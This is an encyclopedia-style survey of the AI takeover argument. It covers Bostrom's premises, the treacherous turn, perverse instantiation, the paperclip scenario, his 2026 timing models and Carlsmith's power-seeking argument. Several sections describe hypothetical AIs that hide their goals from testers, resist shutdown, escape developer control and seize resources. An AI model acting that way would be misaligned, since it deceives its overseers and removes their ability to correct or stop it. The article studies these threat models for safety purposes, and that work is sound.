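# Existential risk from artificial general intelligence: the AI takeover argument and the philosophical debate about it

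## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial general intelligence is the possibility that AI systems at least as capable as humans will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Most of the philosophical literature on it concerns AI takeover, an event or process in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a takeover is likely enough to deserve urgent attention. Others think it is very unlikely, or that people who worry about it are asking the wrong question.

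The argument is that humans dominate other animals because of what human brains can do, and machines could come to exceed humans in the same abilities, including planning, invention and persuasion. Even machines that hate no one could have goals that conflict with ours, because researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a machine ends up with the goals its builders intended. The more capable side would probably win such a conflict, and humans would keep only what the machines had reason to leave them.

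Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean capable enough to threaten humanity's survival, so the first premise is only about ability, and goals and safeguards fall under the second. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that to escape human control in a severe way, AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity to do so. On this account, even a system with the capabilities to seize power is no danger if it has no tendency to try or cannot reach anything important.

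### Machines and their goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does at least as well as humans at most or all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is a stronger notion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the takeover argument its best-known form, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Earlier, Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had marked the boundary with examples. The chess computer Deep Blue falls outside it, being good at one narrow thing. So does the scientific community, which achieves what no individual could but is too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.)

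The argument may not require superintelligence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a route they call "supernumerosity", in which millions of AIs of roughly human ability run large parts of the economy and of weapons systems, and strategic competition between them and humans ends in destruction. Bostrom had already observed that copying an existing artificial mind costs almost nothing beyond the hardware, so AIs could reach such numbers quickly.

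An agent is a system that acts on beliefs about the world to achieve its goals, as a purchasing manager does and a pocket calculator does not. Bostrom thought that a general superintelligence would be better understood as an autonomous agent than as a tool, since it could take the initiative and make its own plans. Critics dispute whether advanced AI must take this form. Calling a system an agent does not settle whether it is conscious. Bengio and colleagues define even deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and leave open whether the system experiences anything.

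An agent wants its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals as means to them. For most people who want money, it is an instrumental goal. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) gives an example that shows why the difference matters for AI. Someone tells a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Solving the problem is its final goal, and computing power is an instrumental one. The person had many aims and cared far more about staying alive than about the solution, but the machine has no other final goal to weigh against solving the problem.

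That machine is misaligned, meaning that the goals it pursues do not match those that its developers, or humanity, want it to pursue. These two standards can conflict, because an AI system might do exactly what its developers want while most other people would be appalled by it. Bengio and colleagues therefore let the group whose wishes count vary with context, from developers and users to particular communities or society as a whole. The mismatches that matter for the takeover argument are so large, in a system so capable, that the system would have reason to act against human control.

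### What would count as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserved the term "existential" for risks both global and terminal, whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm must be permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Permanence also explains why people who use the concept care about small probabilities. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argued that on many theories of value even a slight reduction in such risks has enormous expected value, since the entire future is at stake.

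Someone can accept that AI poses an existential risk and still expect things to go well, because calling something a risk does not mean predicting that it will happen. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because people could not rule it out with the knowledge they had.

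Bostrom's wording does not obviously cover a machine civilisation that kills every human and then flourishes, because a superintelligence built on Earth is itself Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom plainly meant to include this case, since his paper lists a superintelligence that annihilates humankind among its extinction scenarios. The philosopher Toby Ord later defined existential risk in terms of humanity itself, as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts Ord's definition.

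Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four outcomes for humanity over the next few thousand years. They count three of them as humanity not surviving, and extinction is the clearest of these.

| Outcome | What happens | Has humanity survived, in their usage? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Human life ends completely | No |
| Near-extinction | The human population falls drastically over thousands of years | No |
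| Loss of autonomy | AI systems become so dominant that humans can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny | No |
| Loss of political control | AI systems govern humanity, but may leave people a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives | Yes |

The three philosophers treat this as a choice of terms and invite readers to substitute their own, while noting that a stricter definition of doom makes it less probable. Suppose that machines govern competently for thousands of years, and that people marry, paint and change jobs as they please but can never again choose their rulers. Humanity has survived in the three philosophers' sense. Whether this is an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition depends on whether humanity has lost its long-term potential, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Two forecasters could therefore expect this same future and report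 very different probabilities of catastrophe. The broader term "disempowerment", humanity's loss of the power to shape its own future, covers both loss of autonomy and loss of political control, and humans may survive either.

The philosophers use "loss of control" to mean AI rule over humanity, but the term has another meaning in policy documents. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a less demanding definition, in which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that its operators could not switch off for an afternoon might meet the European definition but fall well short of the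 other. Neither definition implies that AI systems rule over anybody. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), extinction or catastrophe need not follow even if humans can never regain control. Takeover is narrower than either definition, since it requires decisive control over the world.

### From Butler to Bostrom

The worry is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, who later became a novelist. Butler treated levers, watches and steamships as early members of a new kingdom of life, and proposed that humans were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. He expected man to become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". The machines would treat humans kindly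 because they would depend on them for repairs and reproduction, though Butler admitted that this dependence might one day end. He nevertheless closed by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how much of the letter is a joke, but in the future it describes, humans lose power but stay alive.

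Butler reworked the letter as the "Book of the Machines" in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne recounts in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. Around 1951, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester called *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*. He asked his audience to assume that intelligent machines were possible. Such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, as he said they do in *Erewhon*. In the novel, the machines never take control, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out. Turing's reasons concern the machines' ability and do not explain why their aims would clash with ours.

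The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, gave a lecture at IBM titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He predicted that machines able to design better machines would bring either utopia or the extermination of the human race, and said the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. A year later Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that it would be difficult to make "the purpose put into the machine" match what people actually prefer, as recounted in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) named the process of machines improving machines the "intelligence explosion". That paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

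The idea reached a wider audience in the 1990s. Vernor Vinge (1993), who also wrote science fiction, quoted Good at length in *Technological Singularity* but complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing conclusion, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he thought competition between countries and companies would defeat any ban. He wrote that human extinction was one possible result and perhaps not the most frightening, and he asked readers to consider the various ways humans treat animals.

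The notes to Bostrom's 2003 paper show how much he took from this circle. He cites Vinge and the economist Robin Hanson on a sudden transition to superintelligence, and Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil on how soon it might come. He relies on Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, for the technologies a superintelligence might develop. Eliezer Yudkowsky is his source for the proposal that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, and for informal experiments in which a person playing a confined AI tried to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. Yudkowsky also helped to organise work on the problem. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes an institute whose purpose was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Most parts of the argument had therefore appeared before 2014, though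 they were scattered across lectures, essays and web pages.

### Takeover and misuse

People could also misuse AI to do terrible things to others. A terrorist group might have a model design a virus, or a dictator might use one to run a police state. A misused system does what some human wants, and the danger comes from that person's aims, whereas in a takeover the AI systems themselves hold control.

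Bostrom distinguished deliberate misuse from design mistakes early on. His 2002 paper lists a doomsday virus made by a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" separately from a badly programmed superintelligence. His 2003 paper makes a similar distinction within AI. The creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves, or well-meaning programmers might make a serious mistake when designing its goals. Bengio and colleagues likewise classify loss of control as a malfunction and discuss malicious use separately.

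The remedies differ too. Better methods for making an AI system do what its operator intends should lower the risk of takeover, but they would not protect against an operator who intends murder, and could even make the system more useful to such an operator. Vetting customers may stop a terrorist, but it does little to stop an AI system that is itself trying to take over.

Some cases involve both misuse and takeover. A person might instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, out of a conviction that humans ought to have less control over AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also mentions people deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. If whoever released such a system then lost control of it, the misuse could lead to takeover. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise a different borderline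 case, in which an AI of modest power slightly strengthens an already formidable terrorist group, and the group destroys humanity. One could fairly blame terrorism for that instead of AI. Their general analysis includes both misuse by terrorists and rogue AI among the routes to destruction, so a probability of doom in their sense covers more than takeover.

The Singapore document includes a further route to loss of control, in which AI systems slowly accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence without anyone misusing them or any of them rebelling. When this comes from over-reliance on AI, Bengio and colleagues call it "passive" loss of control, as distinct from the "active" kind, in which systems themselves undermine oversight.

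### The positions and what divides them

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with the wrong final goal could overpower humanity in pursuing it, and that people could easily give it such a goal by mistake. Other writers accept much of this but have reworked the argument for AI systems that developers train on data, whose goals nobody writes down. A third group expects humanity to lose power gradually, without any revolt. Some sceptics deny that machines have, or will soon have, the kind of intelligence or wants that the argument requires. Others, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, question whether worries about extinction deserve serious attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this criticism far better represented in the media than in academic work. Behind these positions are disagreements about whether greater intelligence brings better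 goals, and whether most goals would lead an AI to seek power, that is, to gain or keep the ability to influence outcomes. People also disagree about whether an AI could acquire the means to take over, how much the behaviour of existing systems reveals about more capable ones, and what probability, if any, the evidence can support.

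## Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could take over

Bostrom developed the argument over eleven years. In 2003 he introduced the paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and suggested that the first superintelligence might have no rivals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated two general theses about goals, and his 2014 book combined them with an account of how an AI could get from a laboratory to control of the world. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, bases the takeover step on three premises, about power, orthogonality and convergence. The conclusion needs two more premises, both of which appear in Bostrom's texts. The full argument, which assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence, runs as follows.

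1. Advantage: the first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.
2. Orthogonality: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
3. Error: its builders could easily give it a final goal that leaves out most of what people care about.
4. Convergence: a wide range of final goals would give it reason to acquire resources and remove threats.
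5. Conflict: people need some of those resources, and people may be among the threats.

Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, the thing to expect unless people do something specific to prevent it.

### What each premise contributes

The advantage premise concerns a superintelligence's ability to take over. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would plan better than anyone else and would soon invent new technologies, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. He thought it could then bring about almost any outcome and defeat attempts to interfere. Such an AI could form a singleton, which Bostrom defines in *Superintelligence* as a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. A world government could also be a singleton, and a singleton need not be bad. Bostrom thought a superintelligence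 with philanthropic goals could end disease and poverty, so the outcome depends heavily on the AI's goals.

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a much more intelligent mind would not necessarily be a kinder one, though many people expect it to be. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that someone can have this skill without having sensible goals. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom allows some exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay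 clever for long. Some philosophers reject the thesis or think it proves little.

Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choice. The error premise therefore needs separate support. Bostrom argues for it on the grounds that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That argument applies to a machine whose programmers write down its goal, but developers do not make today's leading systems that way.

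Convergence lets people predict something about a superintelligence without knowing its final goal. Bostrom lists five instrumental goals that would serve many final ones:

- staying in existence, because an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it is still around
- keeping its present final goals, because it will work for them later only if it still has them
- becoming more intelligent and better informed
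- getting better technology
- acquiring resources

Bostrom credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes Omohundro's word "drives", which suggests an inner urge. He observes that people have no drive to fill in a tax return but do it to avoid getting into trouble.

Each item has exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that wants others to trust its promises may have reason to alter its goals. Software can copy itself, so the survival of its goals may matter more to it than the survival of any particular machine. Bostrom had earlier found the stability of goals reassuring, because a superintelligence that starts out friendly should stay friendly, just as a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that starts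 out with a bad goal will try to keep it.

Resources matter most for the catastrophe. Bostrom argues that even a machine without rivals would have reason to keep acquiring them, because with mature technology matter and energy can serve almost any goal, and self-copying space probes would make more of them very easy to get. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build defences for that planet, or computers to plan its affairs. Bostrom states the conflict premise in another footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

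### From the laboratory to control of the world

Bostrom's 2014 book makes the advantage premise more concrete by describing a takeover scenario in four phases. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, summarises the scenario.

The scenario begins before criticality, when researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can help improve its own design. At first the researchers do most of the work, but the system becomes more and more useful to them.

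Self-improvement begins in earnest when the AI contributes more to its own progress than the researchers do. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and an intelligence explosion follows. During this phase the AI may acquire whatever "superpowers" it still lacks. Bostrom names six: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. By his definition, an AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. It need not begin with all six, because an AI that is very good at AI research could use that skill to acquire the others.

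In the next phase, covert preparation, the AI makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to share its developers' aims, and escapes their control if it needs to. An AI has reason to prepare covertly only if its goals conflict with its developers' and it could still lose an open contest, so this phase depends on the premises about goals as well as the one about power.

In the last phase, the AI acts openly because nobody can stop it any longer. It may begin by killing humans to remove opposition.

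Bostrom thinks an AI would need much less ability once it had no opposition left. He argues that a patient and prudent singleton could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with only humanity's present intelligence. If he is right, the difficult part of a takeover is defeating everyone else. To support the idea that an AI could do this, he points out that a slight advantage in mental abilities gave humans their power over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis rejects this inference. The scenario shows that the phases fit together, but not how likely an AI is to get through them.

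### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom explains why testing an AI before trusting it might not help. He imagines decades in which AI spreads through transport, industry and the armed forces. A driverless truck crashes, a military drone fires on civilians, and engineers respond with smarter systems that make fewer mistakes. People conclude from the statistics that smarter AI is safer. Those who predicted disaster have repeatedly been wrong, and large industries and many scientific careers now depend on further progress. Then a team tests a more general AI in a closed environment. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the team lets it out, and it turns against humanity.

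In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it starts to pursue its own goals without warning or provocation. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, explains that the AI's behavior changes because a weak agent gets more from trade and cooperation than from fighting, while a strong one can take what it wants and resist anyone who tries to shut it down.

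A friendly AI would pass the tests, and so would an unfriendly one that understood what would happen if it failed. If both are almost certain to pass, a pass is almost no evidence of which one the team has built. Someone who thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance of an unfriendly AI should still think so afterwards. This holds only if the AI can recognise a test and hide its aims competently. A less skilful deceiver would sometimes get caught, so testing would be informative.

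Bostrom warns that an AI biding its time may not be doing so for its own sake. If it expects its programmers to scrap it and build a successor with a similar goal, it might malfunction in some interesting and reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure place more trust in the next system.

A treacherous turn can also happen without any earlier deceit. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do this is to answer questions well, earn money and be pleasant company. Then the AI becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Even a perfect lie detector would have found no deceit before that moment, because the AI's good behaviour was sincere.

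### Goals that go wrong when taken literally

The electrodes are an example of what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves its goal as stated, but in a way that the people who stated it would hate. The same reading group's *Superintelligence 12* gives another example, in which an AI with the goal of making people smile manipulates their facial muscles directly. Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence would know what people meant, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what its programmers had in mind. Similarly, a tax lawyer may know exactly what a legislature intended and still tell a client to use a loophole. An AI whose goal is to maximise a reward signal might take control of the signal, a failure known as wireheading.

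An AI can also pursue a goal in the intended way and still do terrible damage if it converts most of the available resources into infrastructure for the task. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion and argues that modest goals may not prevent it. His example is an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might be 99.9 per cent sure that all 32 meet the specification, and another inspection might raise that to 99.99 per cent. Each further check would add less confidence than the last, but the AI gains nothing by stopping, so it keeps checking and acquiring more resources to check with.

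His conclusion holds only if acquiring the extra resources sacrifices nothing the agent cares about and the agent has nothing better to do. An agent that aimed only to be 99 per cent sure would already have stopped. According to the reading group's notes, a short time horizon or some kinds of aversion to risk would also make large investments less attractive. This does not show whether developers could reliably build in such limits.

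In Bostrom's last category, mind crime, an AI harms conscious minds that it simulates. For example, it might simulate conscious people to study human psychology and then delete them. This could be a moral disaster on a huge scale, though it would not by itself harm anyone outside the computer. In 2003 he had also described a subtler failure, a "false utopia" that would seem desirable to people today but in which humanity had irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

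### The paperclip case, step by step

Bostrom's original paperclip example is only a few lines long. In it, a mistake in the design of a superintelligence's goals leads it to turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He fills in the steps between the mistake and this outcome in his later writings.

| Step | What happens | Premise at work |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Programmers give an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, with no limit and no concern for people | 3 (error) |
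| Growth | The AI becomes superintelligent and still wants only paperclips | 2 (orthogonality) |
| Planning | It works out that more computing power, better machines and more metal mean more paperclips, and that there will be fewer if people change its goal or switch it off | 4 (convergence) |
| Concealment | While people can still stop it, it runs the factory well and keeps its plans to itself | 4 (convergence) |
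| Breakout | It becomes so powerful that nobody can stop it | 1 (advantage) |
| Conversion | It turns the matter around it into factories, including what people need to live | 5 (conflict) |

In Bostrom's paperclip example, the machine follows its instructions throughout and never becomes angry. According to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Bostrom devised the example to show that it is a mistake to picture superintelligent machines as particularly clever maths nerds. Paperclips stand for a wide class of badly chosen goals, so pointing out that no sensible company would ask for this one doesn't answer the argument. A better reply would show that one of the steps in the argument fails. For example, if the AI never got far enough ahead, its owners would discover an alarming plan and switch it off.

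### What the argument can do without

Bostrom usually writes about one dominant AI, but several could take over together. Supernumerosity, the route through millions of roughly human-level AIs, has no single ruler. The argument is weaker without a single dominant AI, however, because Bostrom's case for unlimited resource acquisition is about a singleton. He concedes that agents with rivals of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and says that nobody yet fully understands the strategic considerations in such a world. Anyone who argues for a takeover by many AIs must therefore explain why they would combine against humans, or why people would lose out as the AIs competed with one another.

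The argument also doesn't require a fast takeoff, meaning a quick passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In 2003 Bostrom thought this passage might take days. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom 2014) gave two reasons why control could pass suddenly to machines: recursive self-improvement, and a "computing overhang", in which plenty of powerful hardware already exists when software that can exploit it is developed. By the time of the book, according to the reading group's *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom considered a fast or medium takeoff likely without excluding a slow one. A fast takeoff makes the advantage premise easier to believe, because a project a few months ahead of its rivals could end up overwhelmingly ahead. In a slow takeoff, rivals would stay closer and people would have more time to notice and correct mistakes, but the argument still works if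 some AI, or some group of them, eventually becomes too strong to resist.

Bostrom claims only that a wide range of final goals would lead many agents towards the same instrumental goals. The argument map makes the stronger claim that all superintelligent systems would seek as many resources as possible, whatever their final goals. Bostrom's argument requires convergence only for the goals that people are likely to produce by mistake, so a few strange goals that would leave humanity alone do not refute it.

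The conclusion does not follow without the error premise. If developers intended good goals and could reliably give them to a superintelligence, the other four premises could all be true without anyone dying.

### Bostrom on whether to wait

Bostrom ended his 2003 paper by advising people to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He argued that someone would probably build it sooner or later and that it could protect humanity from other existential risks, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. His 2014 book gives considerations for and against delay. One is the principle of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Another is that society will prepare seriously only when a large research effort is under way, so an early start leaves more time to prepare.

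In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when developing superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the more familiar comparison with Russian roulette.

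Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, average life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it immediately kills everyone. A launch increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The limit on *x* depends heavily on how many years success would add. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

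The choice is not simply between now and never, so Bostrom next lets the risk fall as safety research progresses. Waiting makes a launch safer, but people continue to die in the meantime. The wait that maximises expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. Take a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The formula gives a wait of a little over nine years, after which humanity would launch with about a 19 per cent chance of extinction. Few people would call that safe. The model accepts it because, by then, another year's safety work would save fewer expected years of life than another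 year's deaths would cost.

More elaborate versions also account for discounting of the future, better quality of life after success and aversion to risk, and in most of them the best delay is still fairly short. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a real AGI to study, and to slow down again after they have solved the easier problems. A pause would therefore achieve most between the creation of AGI and its full deployment, and it might last for months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, speeding up development to reach that stage sooner is worthwhile.

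He is wary of how governments would impose a pause. A ban could, for instance, drive the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead to take extra precautions, though he notes that current leads last only a few months. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that he repeated the case against long delay on a podcast in November 2026 and suggested that his lifespan estimate might be conservative.

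The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Todos morrem mesmo* (2026), presented the paper as a reversal by the godfather of the "doomers". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position accelerationism and says he finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom still holds the premises of his earlier argument. In *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, an interview with the Swiss news site watson, he says that aligning AI with human values is far from solved and that the risk remains considerable. He also still separates intelligence from good motives. In NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware*, he says that current systems discuss moral philosophy better than many philosophers, but that the worry is they could be like a clever psychopath who has read all the philosophy and does not care. He adds that AI systems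 can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, an ability that a treacherous turn would require.

The larger change is in whose interests Bostrom counts. In the 2014 book, he argued from an impersonal standpoint, which counts everyone who might ever live, and put reducing existential risk first. He estimated that the reachable universe could support the equivalent of 10⁵⁸ human lives. The 2026 models leave out all of those lives. Bostrom cites, and does not retract, his earlier work showing that even very long delays can be best from the impersonal standpoint if they lower existential risk. In a preface to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had planned to analyse that standpoint too and may never do so. The 97 per cent figure is therefore not his overall verdict on how much risk humanity should accept.

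Bostrom has softened his takeover argument in two places. He told watson that developments so far are better than one might have feared, because AI has improved visibly from year to year, whereas a sudden breakthrough would have left much less time to prepare. He also now says that a misaligned superintelligence is far from certain to kill everyone. This weakens the last step of the paperclip case, in which a machine with the wrong goal and no rivals leaves nobody alive. He even suggests that, on his assumptions, people alive today could plausibly accept a 100 per cent chance of misalignment, since the 97 per cent limit applies only to extinction.

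## The argument restated for AI systems that are trained

Bostrom's case for the error premise was about machines whose programmers write down a goal. The developers of today's leading AI systems instead set up a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and choose a way to score its performance. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the score. The finished system may behave as if it had goals, but nobody chose those goals directly, and nobody can yet reliably find them by inspecting the weights.

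Philosophers now mostly discuss a version of the takeover argument that allows for AI systems being trained. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI, one of which they call the Problem of Power-Seeking. The leading formulation of that argument is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

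### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what will happen by 2070. He chose a date that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see, but his main reasoning does not depend on that date. Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true. The labels below come from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticises the argument.

1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
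2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Power-seeking: some of the systems that people deploy do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.
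6. Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe.

The possibility premise concerns systems with three properties. "Advanced capability" means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. "Agentic planning" means that they use a model of the world to choose actions that serve their objectives. "Strategic awareness" means that the model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but its model stops at the edge of the board, so it cannot take into account that somebody might switch it off. Carlsmith argues for this premise only briefly, from trends in computing, a public forecasting site and surveys of experts. (He put rough probabilities on all six premises and arrived at about 5 per cent for the whole,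 which he later raised to more than 10.)

Carlsmith's main reason for the incentives premise is that planning is useful. Running a company or a series of experiments means choosing actions by their likely consequences, and a system that cannot do this will be of limited help. Training a system hard enough on some other task, such as predicting text, might also produce planning as a by-product. Carlsmith is cautious here because people have a poor record of arguing that machines must do a task the way humans do it. Someone might once have expected a self-driving car to need a broad understanding of its surroundings, for example. He would be substantially reassured if systems without these properties turned out to do the work just as well. However, splitting the work between simpler programs may not avoid the problem. If one program proposed business plans, another predicted their earnings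 and a third judged whether they were legal, the combination would be a planner even though none of its parts was.

In discussing the alignment premise, Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. An employee who steals from the company is misaligned, while one who gives a bad presentation is incompetent. Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity. If an AI system running an electricity grid supplied only one of two towns during certain storms, people could discover the fault and take the system off the grid. The system would be dangerous if it resisted them, or broke into other computers to get help with its calculations. Carlsmith expects a strategically aware planner with a flawed objective to be dangerous in this way by default, because power is useful for almost any objective. But he treats this as an empirical claim, since training might teach a system never to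 consider such plans, and he says his concepts could mislead in this part of the argument.

Engineers have made other dangerous technologies safe, so Carlsmith also has to explain why AI would be harder to make safe. Aeroplanes became safe after many crashes, and their designers understood the physics. Engineers know much less about why a trained network does what it does. An AI system might also try to look safer than it is, which a plane does not do, and a plane crash does not spread. Carlsmith thinks an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory is a better comparison, because an AI system might copy itself and become harder to stop as it gained power.

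Developers may not need to get a system's goals exactly right. A homeowner can safely hire a contractor who cares only about money, as long as the contractor gets paid and cannot get into the homeowner's bank account. Developers could similarly restrict what a system can access, give it a narrow specialty, or train it to care only about the near future. Carlsmith thinks such measures may well help, but he worries that they become less effective as systems improve, since a good enough hacker can get into the bank account. He also worries that companies will want systems that can manage long projects.

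### From a flawed system to a catastrophe

Even if alignment is hard, people might refuse to use unsafe systems. Carlsmith observes that if developers could not stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, we should expect the robot business to be unprofitable rather than many cats to die. His power-seeking premise is therefore mainly about systems that behave well in tests. He imagines chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of either. Scientists might keep them safely in a laboratory for a while, but then a pandemic starts or an election approaches, and somebody asks them for help. People who refuse to use them lose to people who do. With AI, as with carbon emissions, whoever takes the risk keeps the profit while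 everyone shares the danger. The more organisations can build such systems, the more likely it is that one of them will be careless.

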